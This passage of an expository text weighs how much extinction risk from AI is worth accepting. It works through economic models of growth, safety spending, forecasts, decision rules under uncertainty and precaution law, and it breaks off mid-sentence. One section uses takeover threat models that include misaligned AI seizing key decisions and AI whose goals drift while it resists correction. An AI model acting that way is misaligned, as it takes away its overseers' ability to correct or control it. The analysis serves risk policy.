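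Nobody knows whether any present AI system has welfare, or what observation would show that it does. A developer can train a system to claim feelings or to deny them, so its self-reports are weak evidence. It is also unclear whether two identical copies running side by side would count as one beneficiary or two, and whether a system that runs ten times faster would have ten times as much welfare.

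Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the conflict may be milder than it looks if digital minds make the world enormously richer. They consider giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% of all resources and humans the other 0.01%. Measured by total welfare, this is almost as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. In a vastly larger economy, it might also be at least 90% as good for humans as keeping everything. The proposal depends on growth that may never happen and on humans keeping their share.

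### Which decisions survive rough comparison

For human beings, many decisions can tolerate large errors. The table applies the r² test to several earlier examples, treating their figures as welfare.

| Decision | Larger side divided by smaller side | Largest r at which the verdict is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the release that ruins ten people | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Monitor a million AI researchers | 2 | 1.4 |
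| Stop a developer from skipping safety tests | 5 | 2.2 |
| Move $10,000 a year from someone on $1,010,000 to someone on $40,000 | 22 | 4.7 |

These limits apply to the worst case, in which every error favours the same side. If some losers are more sensitive than the analyst assumed and others less, the errors largely cancel in a big population. The main danger is a systematic difference between the groups, such as the one the caste member claimed, and nothing in the release example suggests one. An analyst who rejects Robbins's scepticism may therefore trust a ratio of 1.8 between large, similar groups. She should trust it less if the losers are children or seriously ill people, whose experiences may differ from others' in ways she cannot measure.

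Some decisions require little comparison of one person's welfare with another's. The tax on racing developers left both of them better off, so each only had to compare her own prospects with and without it. Patients do not know in advance whether slow or hasty drug approval is more likely to kill them, and both errors cause the same kind of loss. Extinction risk is similar to the extent that everyone shares both the danger and the benefits, although someone who expects to be left out of the benefits has less reason to accept the danger.

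Comparisons with digital minds fail the test completely. The scale of their welfare could plausibly be anywhere from zero to thousands of times a human's, so a government cannot use any estimate of total welfare to decide how much electricity to reserve for them or whether to give them votes. Such an estimate can still justify a precaution that burdens people very little, such as storing a copy of a system instead of deleting it, provided it would do some good if the system turned out to have welfare.

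## How much risk of catastrophe the benefits are worth

Extinction would kill everyone, so a welfarist can study it through one typical person and mostly avoid comparing people. The welfarist still has to decide how large a risk of death this person should accept in exchange for a much richer or longer life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), Jones calculates this for an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but may kill everyone.

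### Trading growth against survival

In Jones's simplest model, society decides how many years, T, to run the AI. Consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year brings a probability δ of extinction. To keep the mathematics short, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and survivors then consume the same amount every year. Expected welfare is proportional to

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

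The first factor is the chance of survival. The second is the welfare of a year of life at the new level of consumption, for which Jones uses the function

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ)

or ū + log c when the curvature, γ, is 1. Death counts as zero. The constant ū sets how good an ordinary year of life is, and Jones chooses it to match what people pay for safety. A typical American value is about $250,000 for a year of life, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year.

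Running the AI slightly longer adds g × c × u′(c) to yearly welfare, where u′(c) is the welfare from one more dollar, but it also puts δ × u(c) at risk. Society should stop when the two are equal:

u(c)/(c × u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar benefits them less and they would lose a better life by dying. If the yearly risk is 1%, the right side is 10, so society should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

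| Curvature | Years of use | Consumption afterwards, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life is 6 plus the logarithm of c/c₀, so it reaches 10 only once consumption has grown 55-fold. With a curvature of 2, the value is 7c/c₀ − 1, which reaches 10 once consumption has grown by 57%.

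If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never switch the AI on, even with logarithmic utility. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", yet doubling the risk changes the best choice from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to accepting none.

Poorer people would accept more risk. With a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years of her own consumption. At a yearly risk of 2%, she would run the AI for 5.4 years and accept a total risk of 10%, while the average American would accept no risk. A single launch exposes both to the same risk, so a government cannot give each person the level she prefers.

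### Why a ceiling on welfare matters

When curvature is above 1, there is a limit to how good consumption can make a year of life. With a curvature of 2 and today's consumption set at 1, a year at consumption c is worth 7 − 1/c. This is 6 today and stays below 7 however rich people become. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level, nobody should accept more than a one-in-seven risk of death for infinite wealth. Logarithmic utility has no such limit, but consumption would have to rise 400-fold to double today's welfare.

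Jones's richer model allows for 2% growth without AI and treats extinction as a single risk that society takes when it adopts AI. Suppose today's population and consumption are both 1. The discounted welfare of everyone alive at each date then adds up to

U = ū/r − 1/[(γ − 1)(r + (γ − 1)g)]

Here r is the effective discount rate, which is pure time preference plus the death rate minus the birth rate. Adopting AI raises expected welfare if (1 − δ) times U with AI exceeds U without it. The highest acceptable risk is therefore

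δ* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI)

Jones sets r at 2%. With a curvature of 2, ū is 7, so welfare without AI, at 2% growth, is 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02), or 325. With AI, at 10% growth, it is 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10), or 341.7. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. The table gives the limits for other cases.

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
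|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When the curvature of utility is 2 or 3, infinite consumption adds little welfare because ordinary growth would bring people close to the maximum anyway. With a curvature of 2, a century of 2% growth raises the welfare from a year of life from 6 to about 6.9. But with logarithmic utility, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists mostly use higher curvatures.

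Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also prefer a curvature above 1, in line with most of the estimates they cite. But economists estimate curvature from choices people make at ordinary incomes. Those choices are weak evidence about whether welfare levels off at 55 times today's consumption, where the estimate matters most.

### Why longer lives change the answer

An AI that could make the economy grow by 10% a year might also cure diseases. Jones supposes that it cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With a curvature of 3, the highest acceptable risk then rises from 1.9% to 26.5%.

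Most of this increase comes from longer lives rather than money. The lower death rate reduces r from 2% to 1.5%, so a steady stream of welfare is worth 67 years instead of 50. Longer lives alone therefore justify a risk of up to 25%. Each extra dollar does a person less good than the last, but in this model each extra year of life is as good as the one before, apart from discounting. The 97% limit in Bostrom's model of superintelligence depends on the same assumption.

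Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so longer lives mean a larger population, and the model counts the additional people's welfare. A welfarist who cares only about people alive today would have to exclude the additional people's welfare.

Jones derives his limits by comparing adopting AI immediately with never adopting it. He acknowledges that waiting for safety research may be better even when the risk is below the limit. He also treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's risk is the same. Many people think extinction is worse and would set lower limits.

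### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones assumes that AI is coming anyway and asks what people should give up to make it safer. A typical person has income y, spends x on safety and consumes the rest, c. Extinction happens at the end of the period with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. She maximises

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

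where V is the welfare of the rest of her life and β discounts it. At the best level of spending, the welfare from another dollar of consumption equals the welfare she expects to save by spending it on safety, so u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by c × u′(c) gives

x/c = η × δ(x) × βV/(c × u′(c))

The first term on the right, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests that η is at least 0.01, takes the risk to be 1%, and values the rest of an average American's life at 180 years of consumption ($10 million divided by $56,000). The product is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

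The full model replaces the fixed η with an assumption about how much spending reduces the risk. Without spending, there is a 1% risk of extinction in ten years. Research can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of this removable part, a second year's GDP would remove half of what remained of it, and so on. With a curvature of 2 and no weight on future people, Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. By comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid pandemic, in which the risk of death was about 0.3%.

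| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Research can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |

The best amount to spend is lower when spending works badly, because it achieves too little, and also when it works very well, because a smaller budget is enough.

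To allow for uncertainty, Jones ran 10 million simulations, drawing the inputs at random from ranges he chose. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. Spending nothing was best in 33% of the simulations, typically because the risk was low and hard to reduce, and spending at least 1% was best in 65%. These percentages depend on his ranges, which treated every initial risk from 0% to 2% as equally likely, so they are not probabilities that spending is worthwhile in the real world.

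The value of a life, the curvature and the discount rate have at least some basis in how people behave. Jones assumes the other inputs, which are the initial risk, the date of the danger, the share of risk that research can remove, and how much of that removable risk would be eliminated by spending a year's GDP. The last assumption is the hardest to defend. In the baseline calculation, the best level of spending falls to zero if a year's GDP would remove less than about 15% of the removable risk, and nobody has measured the true figure, which could be 1% or 90%.

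The 15.8% is also hard to reconcile with Jones's own value of a life. Ten years at that rate would reduce each person's consumption by about $88,000 and the risk by a third of a percentage point. Each expected life saved would cost about $27 million, nearly three times the value of a life in the model. Car airbags, an example in the newsletter Platypus Economics, cost about $1.2 million per life saved.

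The mismatch seems to come from the units in the March 2025 draft. The calculation counts ten years of safety spending but subtracts the welfare lost in only one of those years. If it subtracted the losses from all ten, the best level of spending in the baseline would be zero. The 1.8% figure and the simulation results need a similar correction.

Large budgets can still make sense, but only for people who think extinction is considerably more likely than Jones's baseline assumes. With all ten years of cost included, the best amount to spend is 15.8% if the risk is 10%, and 8.3% if it is 5%. In the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

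Jones is on leave from Stanford and works at Anthropic, an AI developer with an interest in how governments answer these questions. The economist Justin Wolfers disclosed the move in Platypus Economics and added that Jones wrote both papers before it.

### A more cautious calculation

Growiec and Prettner let the danger arrive later as well as immediately. They multiply the probabilities of four events: transformative AI arrives (p₁), it takes over the most important decisions (p₂), its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (p₃), and goals that were good at first go wrong later in a system that resists correction (p₄). The probability of catastrophe is

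p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are one half, the danger comes to 19%. Guesses of 1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 give almost the same danger but raise the probability of a successful takeover from 6.3% to 10.5%. Growiec and Prettner think a successful takeover is the only route to explosive growth, because human decisions would otherwise slow the economy down. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about how likely the benefits are.

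In their main example, the economy grows by 30% a year after a takeover and by 1.75% without one, and the discount rate is 3%.

| Curvature | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date if extinction is certain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 42 years after takeover |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

Discounting explains why the dates may seem surprisingly permissive. At 3% a year, welfare in 196 years counts for 0.28% as much as welfare today, so a planner who would accept a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction will also accept certain extinction then. At a discount rate of 0.2%, the earliest acceptable date is more than 3,500 years away. Growiec and Prettner find that society should never develop the technology if the danger instead grows steadily with consumption and curvature is 1.5.

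Their limit for immediate extinction is far lower than Jones's limits, mainly because they implicitly put a higher value on being alive. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the level at which life becomes better than death. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, that level would be 85 cents a year. With a curvature of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. If it were worth six and the rest of their example stayed the same, the highest acceptable risk would be about 16% instead of 0.28%.

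Jones's value fits better with what people pay for safety, so the 0.28% limit is weak evidence that almost any risk is too high. The comparison also shows that the acceptable risk depends on both the curvature of utility and the level of consumption at which life becomes worth living, which is the same zero point that prioritarians need.

Growiec and Prettner also estimate that people with logarithmic utility would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to eliminate a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They conclude that the world spends far too little on safety research, citing an estimate that spending to reduce catastrophic risk from AI was about $50 million in 2020. They are probably right that $50 million was far too little. But 87.5% of consumption is the most that guaranteed safety could be worth, and no amount of spending can guarantee safety. The right budget also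 depends on how much risk each dollar removes, which their model leaves out.

### Adding future people

Jones's spending baseline counts only people alive today. When he adds one future generation the size of the present population, the best level of spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. He values each future life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, which triples what society would lose in a catastrophe. If the calculation included all ten years of cost, the same change would raise the best level from zero to about 3%, so the case for spending anything on a 1% risk would depend on counting future people.

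Humanity might last for far more than one generation. Bostrom, in *Astronomical Waste*, argued in 2003 that very advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy lives across the reachable universe, so every year of delay loses a great deal of welfare. He concluded, however, that utilitarians should maximise safety rather than speed. Suppose a civilisation could flourish for a billion years. Raising its chance of surviving by one percentage point is worth 10 million years of that future, so a utilitarian should accept a delay of a thousand years to achieve it. (His 2026 models favour much shorter delays because they count only people alive today.)

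Giving more weight to the future can raise the acceptable risk as well as lower it. Jones lowers the discount rate in his growth model so that later generations count for more. With a curvature of 2 and infinite consumption, this reduces the highest acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the limit from 30% to 91%, because each of the many later generations would live longer.

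The 91% figure depends on the population growing at a permanently higher rate, because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed. If the number of births were the same every year, doubling lifespans would justify a risk of at most 50%. Even the 50% limit assumes that society must either adopt AI now or keep 100-year lifespans for ever. If ordinary medicine could double lifespans a century later, a patient society would have little reason to take the risk.

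### What governments can justify without the far future

A government that gave full weight to distant generations might have to impose almost any burden on its own citizens. If 10¹⁶ people could live in the future, a programme that cut the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save 10 million lives in expectation. At $10 million each, those lives would be worth $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year.

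Shulman and Thornley think this makes the longtermist argument unsuitable for democratic governments. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* argues that the case for preventing catastrophes does not depend on it, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more prevention. For example, a programme that cut the risk of a catastrophe killing all 340 million Americans by 0.1 percentage points would save 340,000 lives in expectation. At $10 million per life, that benefit is worth $3.4 trillion, far more than the programme's cost if it were $400 billion.

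This is a strong reason for governments to do more, since people can accept it whether or not they care about the far future. But like Jones's calculation, it still needs evidence that a programme exists that would reduce the risk by 0.1 points for the money.

It also works better for large countries than for small ones. A country of five million people would count only $50 billion of benefits from the same programme and leave others to pay. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), a minister gives this as one reason governments are likely to underinvest in reducing extinction risk, since safety is a global public good. Another is that externalities fall on future generations.

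A government can justify doing more to prevent catastrophe than its citizens' own safety warrants, without accepting every conclusion of longtermism. Many citizens also want humanity to survive for other reasons, and a welfarist can add whatever they are willing to pay for that to the value of preventing catastrophe. But the amount depends on how much living people care about future people, so someone who thinks future welfare matters in itself will find it too small.

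### Whether slower growth is safer

Jones assumes that a world without advanced AI faces no risk of extinction, as do Growiec and Prettner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that dangerous technologies may already exist, in which case stopping progress would leave people exposed to them indefinitely. They find that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may be high.

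Faster progress can reduce the total risk of extinction by bringing solutions sooner. Suppose humanity must pass through a dangerous stage of technology that lasts 50 years and carries a 0.2% yearly risk of extinction. The total risk is about 9.5%. If progress were twice as fast and the yearly risk stayed the same, the stage would last 25 years and the total risk would be about 4.9%. Even if faster progress raised the yearly risk, the total would fall as long as the yearly risk less than doubled.

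A richer society also loses less welfare by giving up consumption for safety. With a curvature of 2, doubling consumption cuts the welfare from an extra dollar by three-quarters. Risk may therefore rise at first and then fall as a country grows richer, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. But in the 2025 model, as Growiec and Prettner describe it, humanity survives indefinitely only if the share of output it withholds from consumption approaches 100% fast enough.

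In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish state risk from transition risk. State risk comes from living with a dangerous technology, so it builds up over time, as in the example above. Transition risk comes from introducing a new technology. If each of ten inventions carries a 1% risk on the day people first use it, the total risk is about 9.6% whether they introduce all ten in a decade or over a century. Moving faster then doesn't reduce the risk, and it increases the risk if it leaves less time for testing.

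In a 2024 abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner restricted their claim to progress that speeds up equally in every field, which limits what their result can show about AI. A race between AI companies speeds up one dangerous technology and may take researchers away from making it safe. Slowing that race while medicine and energy keep advancing would be very different from the stagnation they warn about.

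Their point still affects how much risk from AI is acceptable. Suppose that without AI, people faced a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes, and that a successful AI would remove it. In Jones's model, with a curvature of 2 and 10% growth, the highest acceptable risk would rise from 4.9% to 9.6%. But AI could also increase other dangers, for example by making it easier to design a deadly virus.

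### The person-affecting reply

On a person-affecting view, extinction next year would be terrible for the eight billion people it killed, but unborn people would lose nothing, because they would never exist. The enormous numbers of future lives in Bostrom's 2003 argument would then not count, and Jones's spending baseline would reasonably approximate what is at stake.

Whether to hurry depends heavily on whose lives count. If only the present population counts, saving the 62 million people who die in a year is worth up to about 0.8 percentage points of extra extinction risk. If ten future generations of eight billion people each also count, the limit falls to about 0.07 points.

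The person-affecting view has trouble with decisions that change who will be born. The date on which AI arrives would affect where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After a few generations, hardly anyone alive would have existed if the date had been different. On a strict version of the view, almost nothing that happens to them would count in choosing the date. Nor would a government have any reason to avoid burying waste that will poison people in 300 years, provided the decision to bury it changed who was born.

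Miserable lives raise another problem. Most people think it would be wrong to create a child who will only suffer, even though the child would not otherwise exist. A supporter can explain this by saying that bad possible lives count against an action but good ones never count in its favour. But if future generations were sure to include some terrible lives, extinction would prevent those lives, and the loss of the happy ones would not count against it. A painless end to humanity could then look like an improvement, which few supporters would accept.

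These objections are good reasons to give possible people some weight, but they do not show how much. Even a little weight makes caution more attractive if humanity's future could be very long.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Evidence could in principle settle some of these disputes:

- How likely AI is to kill everyone, and how quickly research reduces the risk.
- How much safety a given amount of money buys. Smaller programmes could provide some evidence before governments commit a large share of GDP.
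- Whether AI would greatly lengthen lives or mostly make people richer. With a curvature of 3, this changes the highest acceptable risk from about 2% to 26.5%.
- Whether the world would be safe without AI, and whether faster growth makes it safer.

Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed about all of this:

- Whether it matters that possible people never get to exist.
- Whether welfare counts for less because it comes later.
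- Whether extinction is worse than the same expected number of deaths spread across many smaller disasters.

The curvature of the utility function, or how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer, is partly an empirical question and partly a value judgment. Economists can observe how people trade money against risk at today's incomes. But two people who agree about all those observations may still disagree about whether a vastly richer life would be vastly better or only slightly better, and therefore about whether to take a one-in-three chance of extinction.

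## Whether the test works when the probabilities are unknown

A welfarist who has decided how to compare people and how much a richer life is worth still needs a probability of catastrophe to apply the test. An analyst can estimate the probability of a car crash or house fire by counting past cases. AI has never destroyed a civilisation, so every estimate of that risk is a judgement, and the judgements differ enormously.

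### How far apart the estimates are

The largest survey asked 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Its medians were the 5% and 10% that Jones cites, and between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the question. The Forecasting Research Institute got much lower answers in a 2022 tournament. The median AI expert there put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. Participants spent months exchanging arguments, but their estimates barely converged. According to *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), the 25th and 75th percentiles of such forecasts differ by a factor of about 100.

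Other forecasters give much higher estimates. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cites an estimate from the forecasting group Samotsvety of a 25% chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, will take over by 2100. He also uses a 75% figure from the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, for the 18 months in which, on the group's assumptions, AI would go from automating software engineering to beating top experts at nearly everything.

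The estimates differ partly because they answer different questions. Someone who thinks such a rush would be 75% likely to end in catastrophe, but gives it only a 10% chance of happening, could report an overall risk of 7.5%. The rest is real disagreement, which is hard to resolve because a forecaster who says 0.38% and one who says 10% will both look right if nothing happens. Their records on nearer-term questions offer a little evidence. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did, so both groups had underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate somewhat less, though they could still be right about extinction despite their error about mathematics.

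### What the spread does to a decision

Suppose a government must choose among three policies for a new AI system. The welfare figures are invented. Testing loses some benefits through delay, but if the system is dangerous, testing exposes the danger in a small accident instead of a catastrophe.

| Policy | Welfare if the system is safe | Welfare if it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | −1,000 |
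| Test first | 80 | −60 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 |

If p is the probability that the system is dangerous, the expected welfare of release is 100 − 1,100p and the expected welfare of testing is 80 − 140p. Release is best when p is below about 2.1%, testing is best when p is between about 2.1% and 57%, and a ban is best when p is higher.

| Probability that the system is dangerous | Release now | Test first | Ban | Best policy |
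|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 95.8 | 79.5 | 0 | Release now |
| 3% | 67 | 75.8 | 0 | Test first |
| 10% | −10 | 66 | 0 | Test first |
| 25% | −175 | 45 | 0 | Test first |
| 75% | −725 | −25 | 0 | Ban |

The estimates range widely enough to support each of the three policies, so the test cannot identify one that every forecaster would accept. But some disagreements don't change the policy. People who estimate 3% and 25% can agree to test the system without settling which estimate is right, but the median superforecaster and the median AI expert cannot agree on a policy that way.

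A government could average the estimates, but whether it should test or release can depend on how it averages them. Suppose it thinks two forecasters are equally likely to be right, and one says 0.1% and the other 10%. The ordinary average is 5.05%, so the government should test. Some forecasters prefer a geometric average, which multiplies the two figures and takes the square root. That gives 1%, so the government should release. The ordinary average is the right one if the government does think each forecaster is equally likely to be right, because the overall probability is then half of one figure plus half of the other. Nearly all of the 5.05% comes from the more worried forecaster's estimate.

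If the government must make a final choice now, only the average probability matters, but if it can learn more first, the uncertainty matters too. At 5%, testing has an expected welfare of 73. If a harmless inspection could reveal for certain whether the system was dangerous, the government would release a safe one and ban a dangerous one, for an expected welfare of 95. It should therefore accept a welfare loss of up to 22 units for that inspection.

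### Choosing without probabilities

Some decision theorists think a government with so little evidence should not use probabilities at all. Maximin, used earlier to compare the worst-off people in each outcome, can also be used to compare the worst outcome of each policy. In the example, the worst outcomes are −1,000, −60 and 0, so a supporter of maximin would impose the ban, whose worst outcome is 0.

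She would still choose the ban if the chance of disaster were one in a billion and the benefits were a thousand times larger, which is hard to defend as a way of promoting welfare. Her choice also depends on which disasters she lists. If the ban could leave people defenceless against a pandemic that AI would have stopped, at a loss of 500, she would switch to testing.

Minimax regret also counts missed benefits. A policy's regret is the difference between what it achieves and what the best policy would have achieved in the same circumstances. The rule is to choose the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest.

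| Policy | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Test first | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Ban | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Testing wins, which many people would find sensible, but the rule's result can oddly depend on an option that the government doesn't choose. Suppose someone proposes a fourth policy, a crash programme of defences that would be worth 50 if the system were dangerous and lose 50 if it were safe. The largest regret from testing rises to 110, because testing does 110 worse than the defences if the system is dangerous. The largest regret from the ban is still 100, and that from the defences is 150, so the government switches from testing to a ban.

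In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out a less extreme approach, which considers a range of probabilities and judges each policy by its lowest expected welfare within that range. If the government can rule out probabilities below 0.38% and above 25%, the lowest values are −175 for release, 45 for testing and 0 for a ban, so it chooses testing. If it cannot rule out 75%, the lowest value for testing falls to −25, so it chooses a ban. The rule is less sensitive to remote possibilities than maximin, but somebody has to decide which estimates to take seriously.

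### The precautionary principle and the law

Governments have a rule for uncertain dangers, the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, they agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Under this weak version, the government in the example cannot release the system merely because nobody has proved it dangerous, but the principle does not determine whether the government should test the system or ban it. A stronger version requires the developer to show that the system is safe before releasing it.

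Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the precautionary principle already obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction. They argue that precaution has spread from environmental treaties into public health and become a general principle of international law. They combine it with the right to life, which requires states to protect people against threats as well as not to kill them. They consider the alarm among AI experts enough to meet the standard of a threat of serious or irreversible damage.

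The first step is contested. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle, and the International Court of Justice declined in 2010 to read it as reversing the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that this reversal does not yet have enough international support. Their argument that precaution permits a state to act is stronger. In a dispute over asbestos, WTO judges held that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. By analogy, a state could restrict AI without first showing that most experts expect a catastrophe.

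The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom they quote, thinks the case against regulating AI for existential risk at present is overwhelming. He argues that the benefits of AI are substantial and certain, while experts do not agree that the danger exists, so governments should wait until regulators know more. But the risk can be high enough to justify testing even when experts disagree about whether it exists. If half of all experts thought the risk was zero and half thought it was 10%, the average would be 5%, more than twice the level at which testing becomes better than release in the example. And where mistakes are irreversible, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the need for more knowledge is a reason to delay the technology's release rather than its regulation.

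Opponents of precaution often cite Cass Sunstein, who argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle is paralysing because every option carries some risk. Banning a medical AI could kill patients the AI would have saved, so the principle would forbid both the ban and the release. Druzin and colleagues point out that Sunstein makes an exception for possible catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. For these, he supports an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" with a large margin of safety and less demanding standards of evidence, and asks regulators to choose the cheapest means of achieving that margin. This exception supports Druzin and colleagues against McGinnis. However, it does not specify how large the margin should be, and whoever sets it has to weigh the benefits lost against the danger avoided.

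### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Writing about climate change in 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that expected welfare has no finite value for some risks. His result, which he called the dismal theorem, concerns how much a society would give up today for one extra unit of consumption in an uncertain future.

With a curvature of 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much each time consumption halves. If each further halving is ten times less likely than the one before, it adds only 40% as much to the expected value of the extra dollar, and the total is finite. If each further halving is only three times less likely, it adds a third more than the one before, and the total is infinite.

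Weitzman argued that the second case is realistic when people have little data. They have to estimate both the average outcome and how much outcomes vary, and allowing for error in both estimates gives a "fat-tailed" distribution, in which probability falls only slowly as outcomes become more extreme. On a typical such distribution, going from 10 halvings to 20 might make an outcome 16 times less likely, while the extra dollar becomes about a million times more valuable. Weitzman avoided the infinity by limiting how bad an outcome could be. The answer then depends heavily on where that limit is set, and there is little evidence about where to set it.

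William Nordhaus replied the same year that the theorem holds only under restrictive conditions. It requires both fat tails and welfare that falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. People with such preferences would give up almost everything to avoid a minute risk of ruin, yet people cross roads and fly in aeroplanes. The same reasoning would also require unlimited spending against every other conceivable catastrophe at once. Nordhaus accepted that Weitzman had shown how much the choice of probability distribution matters.

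Nordhaus's point is especially strong for extinction. In Jones's model death counts as zero, so extinction loses only the large but finite welfare that people would otherwise have had. But with a curvature of 2, a year of surviving on a millionth of today's consumption would be more than 160,000 times as bad as an ordinary year is good. It is hard to believe that ruin is so much worse than death, so the formula is probably wrong at such low levels. The theorem is better evidence against trusting a standard welfare function in extreme cases than for unlimited precaution. Counting future people brings back a milder version of the problem, because the number of possible lives has no obvious limit.

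### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Economists have also looked for policies that guarantee a tolerable result even when the regulator lacks important information. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a firm that learns about a technology both by expanding it, which is irreversible, and by waiting. The firm may know more than the regulator and may ignore some of the harm to others, but the regulator does not know the extent of either.

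The proposed solution is an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator caps the technology at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, using only its own information. It charges nothing for expansion up to the cap, and it revises the cap as evidence arrives.

Suppose a technology at scale L brings a benefit of 10L if it is safe and does damage of 10L² if it is dangerous. Leaving aside the value of waiting, a regulator who puts the probability of danger at 10% would cap the scale at 4.5. If new evidence cut that probability to 5%, the regulator would raise the cap to 9.5. A firm that bears only a tenth of the damage would want a scale of 45 at the 10% risk, so it goes to the cap. But if the firm privately learns that the risk is 60%, it will choose 3.3. That is still more than society would want, but the expected loss is roughly half what it would be at the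 4.5 cap.

The main idea of the proof is to compare the cap with direct control. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator does not, no policy can beat direct control, so no policy can guarantee a better result. The cap matches direct control when the firm expands to the limit. When the firm chooses to go slower, it has learned something alarming enough to slow even a firm that ignores part of the harm, so society is at least as well off as it would be under direct control.

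A tax does not offer the same protection as a hard limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) show that under a simple tax on development, a firm may become slightly more optimistic each month that passes without a disaster, and always be just optimistic enough to pay the tax and continue. The loss to society can then be arbitrarily large. A hard limit stops the firm however optimistic it is.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, when there are finitely many possible levels of technology, the adaptive limit is the only policy that both has this guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it later. For example, another policy might reward the firm for moving up to the cap, but the regulator would later want to withdraw the reward because it discourages the firm from stopping when it gets bad news.

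The guarantee does not apply when the probability of harm is unknown. In the model, the regulator and the firm start with the same estimate of that probability, and the regulator needs it to set the cap. In the example, a regulator who started with an estimate of 0.38% instead of 10% would allow a scale of about 131. The speed limit therefore helps when a firm knows more than it reveals, but not when experts' estimates of the danger differ by a factor of 100. The model also assumes a single firm that obeys the cap, so it leaves out rivals abroad.

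### A ceiling on risk and a deadline

Gan tests two promises that supporters of pacing want to make. The first is to cap the risk of catastrophe in any month. The second is that no stage of AI development will arrive more than a year later than it would at full speed, since a longer delay might let a rival overtake. Whether a regulator can keep both promises depends on how much protection safety research produces, which nobody has measured.

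In his model a lab divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable AI and safety research. The monthly danger is

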